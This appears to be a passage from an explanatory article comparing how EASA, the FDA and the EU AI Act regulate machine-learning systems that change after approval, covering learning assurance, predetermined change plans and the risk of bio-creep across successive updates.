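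EASA's main addition to existing practice is "learning assurance", which means showing that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the resulting component meets its requirements. The engineers must check that the training data is correct and representative, and that the trained model will work on data it wasn't trained on and in all foreseeable conditions.

The concept paper mainly covers supervised learning, where the training data has labels. It includes some first objectives for unsupervised learning, where the data has no labels, and leaves reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, to a later edition. EASA also limits where companies may use these models. Aviation engineers grade parts from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For now, EASA will not accept supervised learning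 in parts graded A or B, and will accept unsupervised learning only at grade D. It set these limits because it has little experience of such systems in operation, and because nobody has yet settled on a way to show that a critical system meets some of the hardest requirements. EASA plans to reconsider the limits as experience grows.

These limits concern how engineers train a model and how critical its job is, not whether it keeps learning in flight. But learning assurance is much easier to provide for a frozen model. Suppose the hypothetical program monitors engine vibration instead of scans and warns the pilot at a score of 50. Engineers can gather evidence about that version, and again about one that warns at 45. If the program could retrain itself in flight, they would have to show that they had corrected errors in learning that hadn't happened yet. The simplest solution is to stop learning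 before approval, so that the approved version is the one that flies. NASA's F-15 learned in flight, but it was a research aircraft.

| Approach | Main evidence | Moving the threshold from 50 to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | An approved procedure, plus test results for each change | Allowed if the plan lists the change and the tests pass |
| EU AI Act | Changes described in the first assessment, plus measures against feedback loops | No new assessment if the documentation covers the change |
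| EASA learning assurance | Evidence about the trained model | Simplest if engineers make the change and gather evidence before the new version flies |

### Too strict or too lenient?

Some people in the medical-device industry want the FDA to be more flexible. At the webinar, James Domine welcomed the plans but asked why a company can't introduce its first one through a "special 510(k)", a type of application for changes to a company's own device, since the law doesn't mention this restriction. The FDA's Jessica Paulsen replied that reviewing a first plan may require more information than is suitable for a special 510(k), though companies can use one to modify an existing plan. Comments on the draft guidance had also asked the FDA to allow more types of change. The agency says it clarified this in the final text, but *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the types of change were almost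 the same as in the draft.

The best argument for more flexibility is that companies can't foresee every useful change. If hospitals start using a scanner that lowers every score, the program will miss more cases until the company adjusts it. If the company's plan didn't cover that adjustment, the company may have to wait for a new approval while patients go undiagnosed. The stricter approval policies that Feng and colleagues simulated had a similar drawback.

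Plans could be too lenient mainly because of bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive approved updates, which Feng and colleagues studied in response to an earlier FDA proposal for such plans. Comparing each version with both the original and its predecessor reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a plan allows a version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than either. If sensitivity rises from 90% to 96%, the next four updates could all pass while reducing it to 94%, 92%, 90% and then 88%. Comparing each candidate with every approved version, as Feng and colleagues propose, would stop the decline at 94%.

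The FDA limits this kind of decline from one product to the next. A company seeking approval because its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device that was approved before any changes under the plan. But when a company later applies to make a change outside the plan, the FDA asks for a summary of the changes already made under the plan and of the device's current performance, and does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate.

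The AI Act leaves more to the provider, which carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The provider can therefore both write the list of permitted changes and judge whether the system will still meet the Act's requirements after those changes.
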